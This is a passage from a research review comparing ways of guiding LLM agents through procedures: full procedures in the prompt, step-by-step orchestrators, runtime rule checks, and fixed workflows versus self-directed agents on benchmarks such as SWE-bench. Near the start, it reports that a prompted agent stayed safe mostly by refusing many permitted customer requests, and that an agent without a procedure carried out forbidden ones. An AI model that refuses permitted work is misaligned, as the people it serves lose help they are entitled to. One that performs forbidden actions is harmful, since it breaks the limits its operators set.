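| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The agent in the first row had no procedure and did nearly everything users asked, so its results don't show skill. In the hotel domain, it completed every permitted request and every forbidden one. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent became safe mostly by refusing, and it turned away many customers whose requests were permitted. ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so its agent learned about a rule only when it broke one and received a message with the step it had to do first. This seems to have kept it from refusing requests in advance.

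The difference grew with the number of constraints. The prompted agent completed 87% of permitted requests on tasks with one or two constraints, but 18% on tasks with ten or more. ContrAgent's success stayed at 77% or above and its safety at 92% or above throughout. In healthcare, its success was 83%, below the 90% for the agent without a procedure, because the agent sometimes gave up after receiving the message instead of trying again.

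With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the prompt. ContrAgent's safety stayed at 98%, but its success rate fell from 90% to 68%. An outside check can block a weak model's forbidden actions, but it can't make the model good at the permitted work.

Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which various models had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught about 75% of them. They attribute nearly all of the misses to gaps in the contracts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught 55% of 95 such runs. This is hard to reconcile with a live safety score of 98%, because the same model carried out about two thirds of the forbidden requests when it had no procedure. The contracts raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models whose runs they replayed.

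### The whole flowchart in the prompt

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used three procedures written as flowcharts: booking a trip (14 nodes), technical support for the video-call service Zoom (14 nodes) and processing an insurance claim (55 nodes).

In one version, the model had the entire flowchart in its prompt as numbered text and worked through it on its own. In the other, the LangGraph library kept track of the current node and gave the model only that node's instructions. At each decision point, the orchestrator made an extra call to the same model to read the conversation and choose the branch. Each version was tested in 200 conversations per procedure. Claude Sonnet simulated the customer and also scored the results from 1 to 5 on five criteria.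 The table counts a conversation as a failure if it scored 3 or less for completing the procedure.

| | Travel | Zoom support | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, flowchart in the prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Failures, LangGraph | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Model calls per conversation, prompt | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Model calls per conversation, LangGraph | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Cost per conversation, prompt | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |
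| Cost per conversation, LangGraph | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |

The prompted agent failed less often on all three procedures and needed fewer calls. It still cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included the whole flowchart. Even the insurance flowchart took up only about 4,000 tokens, or 2% of the model's context window.

A Claude judge might give higher scores to text that Claude wrote freely than to text that it wrote from a template. Dennis and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score all 1,200 conversations again. It gave the prompted agent significantly higher scores in 11 of the 15 comparisons and the LangGraph agent in none. The prompted agent's advantage in naturalness nearly vanished, which suggests that the first judge was biased on that point. Its advantages in completing the procedure, using the customer's information correctly and staying consistent remained.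 The paper gives only average scores from the second judge, so its failure rates come only from the Claude judge.

The printed examples are less convincing than the averages. In one, the LangGraph agent treated a budget of €2,600 as the total for four travellers, and the customer objected that it was per person. The paper attributes this to the orchestrator losing information, but the simulated customer had called the sum a total a few lines earlier. In the Zoom example, both agents told the customer to check the same microphone setting. One customer replied that this had solved the problem and the other that the setting was already correct, and the judge marked down the agent with the second customer. Over 200 conversations, such accidents should affect both versions about equally, so they don't explain the difference in failure rates, but they make the examples weak evidence about its cause.

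The insurance example fits the researchers' explanation better. A customer who had hit a deer answered a set of questions, and the orchestrator then moved to a node that asked some of them again. The conversation looped and never reached a settlement. Insurance conversations averaged 26.4 turns with LangGraph and 19.0 with the procedure in the prompt.

Dennis and most of the co-authors work at i14, which lets companies create their own specialised models, according to Creative Destruction Lab's company profile, *i14*. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026), a companion paper by four of the same researchers, proposes training a procedure into a small model, at about a hundredth of the cost of prompting a large one. The company therefore has an interest in replacing orchestration frameworks, although this experiment supports using a large general model rather than a specialised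 one.

### Why the results seem to clash

For capable models, the experiments' results differ less than their conclusions do. Schabert and Peters also found that their three larger models got more answers right with the procedure in the prompt. Schabert and Peters still recommend step-level delivery for such models because it produces predictable runs and an audit trail, neither of which Dennis and colleagues measured.

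The studies also scored different things. Dennis and colleagues used a judge to assess how well each conversation went. Their agents had no tools, so no records could show a skipped check. Schabert and Peters, like Xiao and colleagues, scored tool calls and outcomes, which would have missed an agent annoying a customer by asking the same question twice. An agent that handled the conversation smoothly but gave a refund without checking the order would do well with a judge of conversations and badly on a test of grounded success.

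The orchestrators themselves probably matter most. A fixed workflow's advantage in the earlier calculation came from code picking the steps. In Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph setup, the model still picked the branch at every decision point, in a separate call, and could pick wrongly. The agent was also less able to recover from a mistake, because after taking a wrong branch it had only that node's instructions, whereas an agent with the whole flowchart could reread it on the next turn.

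ContrAgent's test, which tried both kinds of control with the same agent and rules, offers some support for this explanation. A second model that judged each call reduced success to 24%, while checks in code left it at 90%.

The result was in the same direction in a comparison where code chose the next node. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested customer service agents on 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other saw one node at a time, as with LangGraph, but the orchestrator chose the next node by applying written conditions to the tool results, such as whether a risk level was acceptable. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of inputs that were correct.

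With GPT-4o, the average rose from 0.56 to 0.72, so hiding the rest of the graph does not always hurt performance. The two agents both scored 0.87 when everything went smoothly, and the gain came entirely from conversations in which something went wrong. When a tool failed, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.86, because the prompted agent often continued, while the orchestrator stopped. When the customer left out necessary information, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.53. The researchers work at Observe.AI, which runs orchestrated agents for its clients. The models date from 2024.

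A model that matches user requests to workflow steps can do damage even if it is rarely wrong. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tested a gate that blocks calls which break a project's rules. The gate relied on a language model to identify the step each request referred to. With standard phrasing, the model was always right, and the agent completed every project without an error. With reworded requests, the model misread 2.3% of them, or about one per 44-turn project, and the agent completed only 78% of the projects. Agents guided only by text did no worse with the new wording.

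The paper also tested a different kind of task, where the agent had to notice from free text that something was due. Qwen3-235B did best when it was only shown an accurate record, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.70 to 0.72 under the gates. A smaller model scored 0.55 when the router's judgement was enforced and 0.63 with no help. Many branches in the flowcharts of Dennis and colleagues required similar judgements, such as whether a customer was having second thoughts, whereas the conditions in the ContrAgent test were mostly facts in a record, such as whether a login had succeeded.

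### How much depends on the model

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* isolates the effect of model strength better than any of the three main experiments, because it changes only how strongly the outside software influences the agent. The agent manages a ten-step purchasing project. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a finished step again. The agent must carry out each due step exactly once, and a project counts as a success only if every turn is correct.

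All four versions have the full project brief in the prompt. The first adds nothing to the conversation. The second shows an accurate checklist at every turn. The third gives a direct instruction, such as a message that a step is already done. The fourth gives the same instruction and also blocks calls that break the rules. Each figure comes from 128 projects.

| Model | Conversation only | Checklist | Instruction | Instruction and blocking |
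|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | 25% | 32% | 68% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 38% | 55% | 84% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80% | 80% | 88% | 95% |

Without reasoning, both models often repeated steps that the checklist they were shown marked as done. An agent that kept its own unverified list did better than one that saw the perfect list (70% compared with 55% for Qwen3-235B). When that model could reason before each reply, most differences between the versions became small enough that chance could explain them. The version with blocking performed almost the same with each model. Its remaining errors came mainly from faults in the software's representation of the project and from steps the agent failed to carry out.

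Like FlowAgent, the version in the last column combines a procedure in the prompt with checks on each action. The three main experiments compared the two approaches as alternatives. Step-level delivery and LangGraph hid the rest of the procedure, and ContrAgent supplied rules only after a violation.

Blocking can still do harm if enforcement is too strict. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial procedures of 2 to 50 tool calls. In one version, the software blocked a call that broke a rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, most for the weakest, and fell slightly for two strong ones. In another version, the software ended the run after three violations of the same rule. For four of the seven models, this was worse than every other arrangement, including no enforcement, because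 the model couldn't recover once the run had ended.

These findings suggest that outside control adds less as models improve, when the task is to remember and apply clear rules. None of the models in the three main experiments was among the leading ones by December 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025, and the open-weight models that Schabert and Peters used have newer versions. The effect sizes will have changed, and the small model's gain from step-level delivery is probably a poor guide to what a leading model would gain. Branching may matter less too, but the results so far don't show a simple pattern. The insurance flowchart had almost four times as many nodes as the travel one and twice as many decision points, yet LangGraph's disadvantage was about 12 percentage points on both.

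Even a capable model can fail when the written procedure omits a rule. In one version of the purchasing project, the brief left out the rule that each step should happen only once. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning, completed 16 of 32 projects. It tended to treat a second mention of a finished step as a new order, which is a reasonable way to read such a brief. When the researchers added the rule, the same model completed all 32 without outside enforcement.

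## Fixed workflows against agents that choose their own steps

In the experiments so far, both sides usually worked from the same written procedure. Four other studies gave the model-directed agent only the task and the tools, left it to choose its own order of steps, and compared it with a workflow whose order a person had fixed. The fixed workflow did better on travel planning and on most of a mixed set of 19 tasks. The agent did better at repairing hardware code, and the two were nearly level at translating old business software. Only the translation study set out to change nothing except who controls the order. The results of the other three also reflect how much work and knowledge went into each side.

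### Nineteen tasks built both ways

Kumar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using their framework for switching a task between a Python program and a ReAct loop. They tested DeepSeek-V3.1 on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, medical calculations, tax forms, trip planning and customer service. Both designs could use the same tools. Some were ordinary functions, and others were "pseudo-tools", which look like functions but send a language model a narrow question and only the context needed to answer it. A third version made a single model call without tools.

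The workflows averaged 0.64 for correctness, compared with 0.56 for ReAct and 0.47 for the single call. The workflows cost $0.70 per 100 cases, ReAct $1.66 and the single call $0.44. The workflows were cheaper than ReAct on all 19 tasks and more accurate on 12. The table shows some of the larger wins and losses.

| Task | Workflow | ReAct | Single call | Workflow cost per 100 | ReAct cost per 100 |
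|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (questions on financial reports) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | $0.12 | $0.95 |
| Income tax | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | $1.01 | $3.49 |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | $0.64 | $0.65 |
| Arithmetic from tables | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.87 | $0.07 | $0.69 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | $0.21 | $0.54 |
| τ-bench retail (customer service) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | $4.75 | $7.03 |

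On FinQA, the ReAct agent did much worse than the same model with no tools, so managing the tools evidently hurt its performance. Kumar and colleagues report that the agents' tool calls often failed because of faulty syntax or unsuitable inputs. A program makes those calls in a form someone has already debugged.

FinQA and the tax task account for more than half of the workflows' lead. On the other 17 tasks, the workflows are ahead by only 0.04 on average. Several of the agent's wins came on short puzzles. The single call beat both designs on two of these, the penguins task and one about geometric shapes. Splitting these puzzles into steps seems to have made them harder.

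The τ-bench result is different because the customer keeps adding information during the conversation. The agent's lead there is only 0.04, or about two of the 54 conversations. The workflow could also adapt, since a pseudo-tool chose among several variants of it and the code followed that choice. But when Kumar and colleagues had the model write a complete program of tool calls for each case before it saw any results, it scored 0.15 on τ-bench, compared with 0.56 for ReAct, because the program couldn't take the customer's replies into account. This version averaged 0.49 across all 19 tasks.

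### What the hand-tuning was worth

Besides their fixed order, the workflows had the advantage of tuning. Over about six weeks, each co-author built and tuned systems for one to three benchmarks, using validation cases separate from the final test. The ReAct agent got a default prompt generated from the task description, which Kumar and colleagues chose in order to withhold the information contained in the hand-built workflow. The gap between 0.64 and 0.56 therefore reflects both the fixed order and the knowledge of which steps work. They didn't test a ReAct agent that had received the same tuning or had the successful steps in its prompt. They explain that tuning agents is slow and expensive, and that some poorly planned ReAct trials cost hundreds of dollars.

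They tested a hand-tuned single prompt, which gives some idea of how much that knowledge matters. The prompt averaged 0.56, the same as ReAct, at $0.46 per 100 cases, and beat the workflow on 9 of the 19 tasks. Much of its improvement over the default prompt came from instructions that suggested a procedure. Without them, its average fell to 0.50.

The tuned prompt failed on tasks that required real tools, scoring 0.00 on the patient records and 0.11 on τ-bench. On the other tasks, it averaged 0.62, the workflows 0.63 and ReAct 0.55. When the question contains everything the model needs, describing a good procedure in a prompt apparently helps about as much as programming it. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) also found that a single call beat a strict staged pipeline with three of the four models it tested.

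A fixed workflow helps little if its steps are poor. In *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026), a language model wrote a workflow for several agents to answer questions about long documents. A single agent using the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored higher on both test sets (48.0% against 40.5%, and 38.0% against 33.0%). Kumar and colleagues' machine-written workflows often beat their hand-built ones, but the model that wrote or revised the machine-written ones used results from training cases.

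### Translating COBOL with only the control changed

COBOL is an old programming language that banks and governments still depend on. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, compared two ways of translating it into Python. They kept the models, prompts, tools and source programs the same and varied only whether a fixed workflow or a language model controlled the run.

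In the fixed version, code applies the model's translation, validates it and tests it in the same order every time, and limits the number of retries. In the model-directed version, the model chooses among the same six tools, which let it read, write and list files, fetch web pages, run commands and manage versions. It also decides how to repair errors and when to stop. The programs come from a standard COBOL test suite and average about 1,200 lines. Each has tests with known correct outputs, so a computer can score the translations.

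Lwin and Kumar translated each program several times and used four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original program.
- **Full success** is the share of runs that produce a program that runs without errors and passes every test.
- **The 5th percentile** is the accuracy that only the worst 5% of a program's runs fall below.
- **Conditional value at risk** is the average accuracy of the worst tenth of runs. If *P*₁₀ is the 10th percentile of accuracy, it equals E[accuracy | accuracy ≤ *P*₁₀].

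Suppose 18 of 20 runs pass every test, one passes 80% of them and one passes 60%. The full success rate is then 90%, average accuracy is 97%, and the worst tenth of runs average 70%. The last figure measures how bad the failures are, which is hard to tell from the other two.

| Model and control | Accuracy | 5th percentile | Worst tenth | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed | 96.6% | 95.9% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
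| Claude Sonnet 4.5, model-directed | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, fixed | 96.9% | 96.2% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, model-directed | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1, fixed | 96.1% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 87.2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1, model-directed | 95.8% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 90.6% |

The fixed order is ahead on the first three measures, but only by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. The model-directed agent is ahead on full success by 1.6 to 3.4 points. The paper's abstract emphasises that the fixed order improves worst-case results and reduces variation without lowering quality, but it doesn't mention full success, the quality measure with the largest difference.

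The evidence for reduced variation is weak. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the worst tenth of runs lies 1.3 points below the average under both kinds of control. The paper gives no margins of error and doesn't report how many times each program ran, so chance could explain differences this small. *FlowScout* (2026) found a much larger effect with its own automatically generated workflows, whose scores varied 62% less, relative to the average, than ReAct's.

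The agent had more full successes but a lower average because its failures were worse. If a fully successful run counts as 100% accurate, the figures imply that the fixed order's unsuccessful runs failed about a third of their tests, while the agent's failed between 44% and 57%. A programmer who plans to finish each translation by hand might therefore prefer the fixed order, while one who can detect a failure and rerun the system might prefer the agent.

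In the summary of the test results, the translations passed more tests (9,006 and 8,986) than the COBOL originals (8,886), which is odd because the originals define the correct output. The counts for the individual groups of programs also don't add up to the printed totals for the translations.

The difference in token use is much larger, up to 3.5 times. For two large groups of programs, the model-directed agent often used 1.75 to 2.25 million tokens per successful translation, while the fixed order used about 400,000 to 700,000. For one of these groups, the paper estimates that each success cost more than $140 with the agent and about $40 with the fixed order. Both estimates imply a price of more than $50 per million tokens, which seems too high for these models, so the token counts are safer to rely on. Lwin and Kumar's case for the fixed order is strongest on cost, since their quality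 results are close to a tie.

### Repairing code for hardware

Engineers often write signal-processing algorithms in MATLAB and then translate them into a hardware description language, which specifies a circuit. *Workflows vs Agents for Code Translation* (Gray, Yotam and Udrea, 2025) compared two versions of an automated translation process on 42 functions at the company Code Metal. The versions differed only in how they repaired syntax errors. In both, a model first wrote three candidate translations, and the stages after the repair were the same.

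The expert-designed script gave the model a long prompt of repair advice, compiled the code, returned the errors and repeated this for up to ten rounds. The agent got a short prompt and three tools, which let it compile the code, search a collection of more than 1,000 correct example functions, or send repair instructions to a second model call that started with a clean context. A third version followed the expert script but added retrieved examples to every prompt.

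The table shows the share of functions that reached simulation and the share that passed the final test of behaviour. The number in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model and stage | Expert script | Agent | Script with examples every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reached simulation | 60.5% | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, final success | 18.3% | 23.2% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, reached simulation | 72.1% | 95.3% | 44.0% |
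| Qwen3-30B, final success | 33.5% | 42.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reached simulation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, final success | 53.5% | 55.8% | 58.1% |

The agent beat the expert script at all three model sizes, with the largest margin at 30B. Gray and colleagues attribute this mainly to an instruction in the agent's prompt to try a fix first and search for examples only when stuck. Adding examples every time hurt the two smaller models. The examples took up space, sometimes had a different structure from the code under repair, and could push precise compiler errors out of the prompt.

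With the 235B model, the version that always added examples scored highest. Gray and colleagues suggest that a large model can ignore irrelevant examples and use the good ones as patterns. But adjacent scores among the three final results at this size differ by about one function out of 42, and they acknowledge that the lead may be due to chance.

The experiment is good evidence that the smaller models should not receive examples every time, but weaker evidence that the model has to decide when to search. A program could follow the same rule by adding examples after a failed compilation, and Gray and colleagues didn't test one. A fixed workflow could also use the agent's short prompts, clean contexts and separate rewriting step.

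The agent also won only after several redesigns. The first version filled its context with tool results and rarely produced any code, and it remained behind the expert script even after prompt tuning. Gray and colleagues later removed a manual lookup tool because results got worse whenever the agent used it. The careful tuning here went into the agent rather than the workflows, the reverse of the 19-task comparison.

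Most of the agent's gain came from getting more code to the simulation. With the 30B model, about 44% of the agent's functions that reached the simulation passed the final test, compared with 47% of the script's. Fixing syntax evidently did not correct mistakes in what the code computed.

### An expert's program for planning trips

Qiu and colleagues tested their Source Code Agent on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent must turn a request into a complete itinerary. A plan passes only if it satisfies both commonsense rules and hard constraints. Commonsense rules, such as returning to the starting city and not eating at the same restaurant twice, apply to every trip. Hard constraints, such as a budget or a preferred cuisine, come from the request.

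With Claude Sonnet 4 as the model, 35.56% of the Source Code Agent's plans passed. ATLAS, a team of agents Google built for this kind of planning, reached 18.00%, and a ReAct agent reached 10.40%.

The expert's program sets the order of steps and also enforces some of the plan's constraints. It keeps a list of the restaurants already in the plan and removes them from the options, and the model then decides which of the remaining ones suits the traveller best. The program excludes hotels whose minimum stay is longer than the visit, and it raises an error if the last city isn't the traveller's home.

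The two sets of rules show where this helped:

| Plans that satisfied every rule of the type | Source Code Agent | ATLAS | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense rules | 54.4% | 31.0% | 16.5% |
| Hard constraints | 38.9% | 42.0% | 39.1% |

The program's advantage came from rules that an expert could write down before seeing any request. It did no better than the other agents on requirements that vary by traveller. Qiu and colleagues say further checks in the program would close this gap, but they didn't add them.

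The expert knew the scoring rules and built them into the program, so Qiu and colleagues also ran 100 tasks in which the other agents were given the same rules as text. The best of these agents, ATLAS, scored 24.5, compared with 37.2 for the Source Code Agent. This suggests that enforcing the rules helps more than only telling the agent what they are, as in the bank experiment by Lim and colleagues. But it is unclear what these scores measure. The paper describes them as the average share of rules satisfied. By that definition, ReAct would have scored about 62 in the main test without the rules in its prompt, yet it scored only 17 here with them.

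Other figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports 11 commonsense violations in 1,000 tasks, yet about 46% of the plans broke at least one commonsense rule. The headline score of 35.56% matches 64 out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set, but three runs of 1,000 tasks could not average to it. If the Source Code Agent ran on different tasks from its rivals, the comparison is less direct than it looks. Enforcing rules in code plausibly improves compliance with them, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

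Qiu and colleagues also say that the advantage grows with the length of the trip. This is true in relative terms, since the program's success rate was 2.3 times that of ATLAS on three-day trips and 3.2 times on seven-day trips. But the difference shrank from 30 to 17 percentage points, because both systems failed more often on long trips. The earlier calculation also predicts that the ratio will grow with the number of steps, as long as the program's coverage doesn't fall.

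Writing such a program may take less effort than the six weeks of tuning suggest. Qiu and colleagues tracked 53 workflows that people at their company, Alibaba, wrote with the help of AI. More than 90% were ready within five rounds of dialogue, meaning that the program compiled, met its own conditions on a trial task and had a reviewer's approval. This is a lower standard than handling most real cases correctly.

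### Known stages

The case for fixed workflows is strongest when someone can list the stages before seeing the input. Assigning customs codes is an example, because the tariff is already divided into chapters, headings and subheadings. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* argues that a model doesn't need to work out stages that the tariff already sets. Its six-stage workflow ranked the benchmark's six-digit code first for 64.2% of 632 products. The paper didn't compare the workflow with an agent that chooses its own steps, so it didn't test this argument.

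Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern in two simulated environments. Household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away, follow a few templates. The Source Code Agent completed 97.0% of these tasks and ReAct completed 91.0%. On 30 science experiments, the Source Code Agent completed 56.7% and ReAct 43.3%, a difference of four tasks. Both failed at growing plants and at genetics, where the agent has to discover things that a fixed procedure can't anticipate.

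*Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a team that replaced a fixed workflow with an agent for reading research papers and proposing improvements to a recommender system. Engineers first wrote the sequence of reading, checking and repair in code, but new kinds of papers often required another branch. They then let the model choose what to read and how to revise its proposal, while code still controlled permissions, budgets and output checks. The new agent sometimes kept reading without settling on a proposal, or reopened a broad investigation after a minor comment. The team therefore made it submit a complete proposal first and then address the objections.

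### Automatic checks

Lwin and Kumar expect fixed workflows to lose some of their advantage when no reliable check is available, because a program needs a clear signal for whether to continue or retry. But an agent can use the same signal. In the MATLAB study, both the fixed workflow and the agent had a compiler, and the agent made better use of it. Automatic checks therefore don't clearly favour either design, but a fixed program's mistakes can go unnoticed when the check is weak.

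*NeuroPilot* (2026) describes a system that uses an agent to organise brain scans. The researchers also tested a version that replaced the agent with hard-coded rules and left the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Both versions reported a successful conversion for all 1,600 subjects, but the output was valid for 94.9% of them with the agent and 86.6% with the rules, which lost data without reporting it. The agent also inspected the converted files instead of relying on the program's report. On another task, choosing how to process each scan, the agent was right for all 1,720 subjects and the rules for 81.0%, with many of the errors on damaged or incomplete inputs. This comparison is harsher on fixed workflows than the others because the rules replaced the model's judgement as well as its control over the steps. A fixed workflow would normally still use a model to interpret a strange file.

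### Reacting to errors and surprises

A fixed workflow can't recover from an early mistake unless it includes a step for returning to an earlier stage. In the tariff workflow, the second stage lists about 40 possible headings. The correct heading was missing from that list in 35 of the 158 cases where the workflow's first choice of heading was wrong. None of the later stages searches again, so the workflow could not find the correct heading in these cases. An agent could notice that none of the options fits and try another search.

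Agents don't always choose their steps well. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before answering. In the fixed version, one component decides whether to search, and others reword the question, run the search and reorder the results. In the agentic version, the model decides whether to search, how to word the query and whether to search again.

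The agent worded queries better, averaging 55.6 on a 100-point scale for how well a system ranks the relevant documents, compared with 52.8 for the fixed version. But searching again helped the agent less than the reordering step helped the fixed version, which scored 49.5 to the agent's 43.9. The agent repeated the search in only 10% of cases, and when it did, about half of the documents were the same as before.

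The agent also had mixed results when deciding whether to search. It did slightly better than the fixed version on questions about finance and English grammar. On checking factual claims, it scored 64.6 to the fixed version's 87.9 on a measure that penalizes both missed and needless searches. The paper attributes the lower score to needless searches, but the agent's recall of 49% implies that it skipped about half of the searches it should have made. A developer could combine the better parts of both approaches by letting the model word the query and having code always reorder the results.

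### The strength of the model

In the MATLAB study, the agent's lead in final success was largest with the mid-sized model, at 8.6 percentage points with the 30B model, compared with 4.9 with the 8B model and 2.3 with the 235B model. Gray and colleagues think that the smallest model was too weak to make syntactically valid code correct, while the largest could repair most syntax errors under either design.

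The travel results also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Source Code Agent passed 40% of tasks and ATLAS 35%, a lead of 5 points instead of nearly 18. With the newer GPT-5.2, the Source Code Agent passed 34.1% and the best rival 15.6%, but Qiu and colleagues didn't run ATLAS on that model. A stronger model can therefore narrow the gap when the rival system suits it, but a newer model doesn't necessarily do so.

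The newest model that any of the four main studies used to compare a fixed workflow with an agent was GPT-5.2, and far stronger models were available by December 2026. Kumar and colleagues used only DeepSeek-V3.1 for their main comparison, in which faulty tool calls and other problems held back the ReAct agents. A model that makes fewer such errors could reduce the workflows' lead in accuracy, but not necessarily their lead in cost, because an agent still has to use tokens to decide what to do next.

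## Where the written procedure becomes the limit

A fixed workflow can hold a model back by failing on cases its designers did not foresee, or by ruling out a better method the model would have found. Both problems should grow as models improve, because a strong model gives up more than a weak one by following a script. Software repair is a good place to check this because developers have run many scaffolds on the same benchmark through several generations of models. Some researchers have had models write the workflow, so that it depends less on what a person foresaw.

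### Software repair across model generations

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from twelve open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

Agentless, which Xia, Deng and colleagues released in 2024, works on these issues without an agent loop. A program takes the model through three stages in a fixed order: locating the faulty code, writing possible repairs, and validating them to select one. Suppose an issue reports that a function for turning titles into web addresses crashes on an empty title. If the model picks that function as the faulty code, but the real fault is in another file that should never have passed on an empty title, the later stages will write and check patches for the wrong code. An agent could run the function, read the error and follow it to the other file,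 but it could also use up its budget on unrelated files.

In 2024 the fixed order was the better choice. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of scaffold design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), reports that with GPT-4o, the fixed workflow Agentless solved 38.8% of the issues, while SWE-agent, a ReAct-style loop with tools for searching and editing code, solved 23.2%.

Mini-SWE-agent is at the other extreme. It is a loop of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model a command line and leaves nearly all the planning and error recovery to it. It solved 52.8% of the issues with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 82.0% with Claude Opus 4.7, and 82.6% with GPT-5.5, the highest score in the June 2026 survey. Stronger models have come out since then.

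Guo and colleagues also compare scaffolds while nominally keeping the model the same. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% across six scaffolds, and scores for "Claude Opus 4 / 4.5" range from 73.2% to 77.6% across three. The narrower second range does not establish that the scaffold hardly matters once the model is good enough, because it mixes two models. The 73.2% comes from Opus 4 and the two higher scores come from Opus 4.5. The first range may also mix versions of the model. Its lowest score is dated June 2024, and at least some of the other runs used an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the June run, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%.

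The last column of the table shows how much failures fell for each model when its best listed scaffold replaced mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Best scaffold with more tools | Anthropic's own scaffold | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 63.7% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 72.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | not listed | 17% |
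| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 18% |

The best scaffold's lead shrank from 10.9 to 4.1 percentage points, but a model that already solves three quarters of the issues has less room to improve. The share of failures the scaffold eliminated fell much less. Even this small decline is doubtful, because mini-SWE-agent ran Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. At a medium reasoning setting it scored 74.4%, which would put that share at 25% for Opus 4.5. The companies' own scores also come from closed scaffolds whose computing budgets outsiders can't check.

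These comparisons are weak evidence about fixed steps in any case, because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent are both loops in which the model picks the next action, and they differ mainly in the tools they offer. The fixed procedure in the survey is Agentless, and its newest result there is 42.0% with DeepSeek V3, a model from 2024. A free loop with a 2026 model does far better than Agentless did with 2024 models, but we don't know from this how well Agentless would do with a 2026 model. Switching Agentless from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its score from 38.8% to 50.8%, since a better model does each stage better even when it can't change the order of the stages.

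Results from a second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, suggest that scaffolds still matter a great deal. The benchmark tests agents on command-line tasks, such as installing software or processing files. Guo and colleagues compared the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds and found a median gap of 13.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold tuned by automated search. The entries come from a public leaderboard, so they also differ in prompts and budgets, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen as more teams enter. Still, gaps this large among models from 2025 and 2026 don't fit the idea that strong models perform about equally well in any scaffold.

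### Five scaffolds with one model

In *ReCreate*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue more directly that scaffolds designed by people cap a model's performance. They compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Together the agents solved 184 issues, but the best one solved only 147, and only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues call the 37 issues that the best agent missed but another solved "scaffold-fixable", concluding that the model could solve them but the best agent's scaffold prevented it.

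However, an agent does not solve the same issues on every run, so five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues in total than any one run. Hao and colleagues did not include this comparison as a control.

A rough calculation shows how much luck could explain. Suppose the five agents were identical, that they always solved *C* issues, and that they had an even chance of solving each of another *N*. An even-chance issue has a 31/32 chance that at least one of five runs solves it, and a 1/32 chance that all five do. The totals would match the study's if

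*C* + (31/32)*N* = 184 and *C* + (1/32)*N* = 52,

which gives about 48 certain issues and 141 even-chance ones. Each run would then solve about 118. In the study, the four weaker agents solved between 102 and 119 issues, so five identical agents could have produced much the same overlap.

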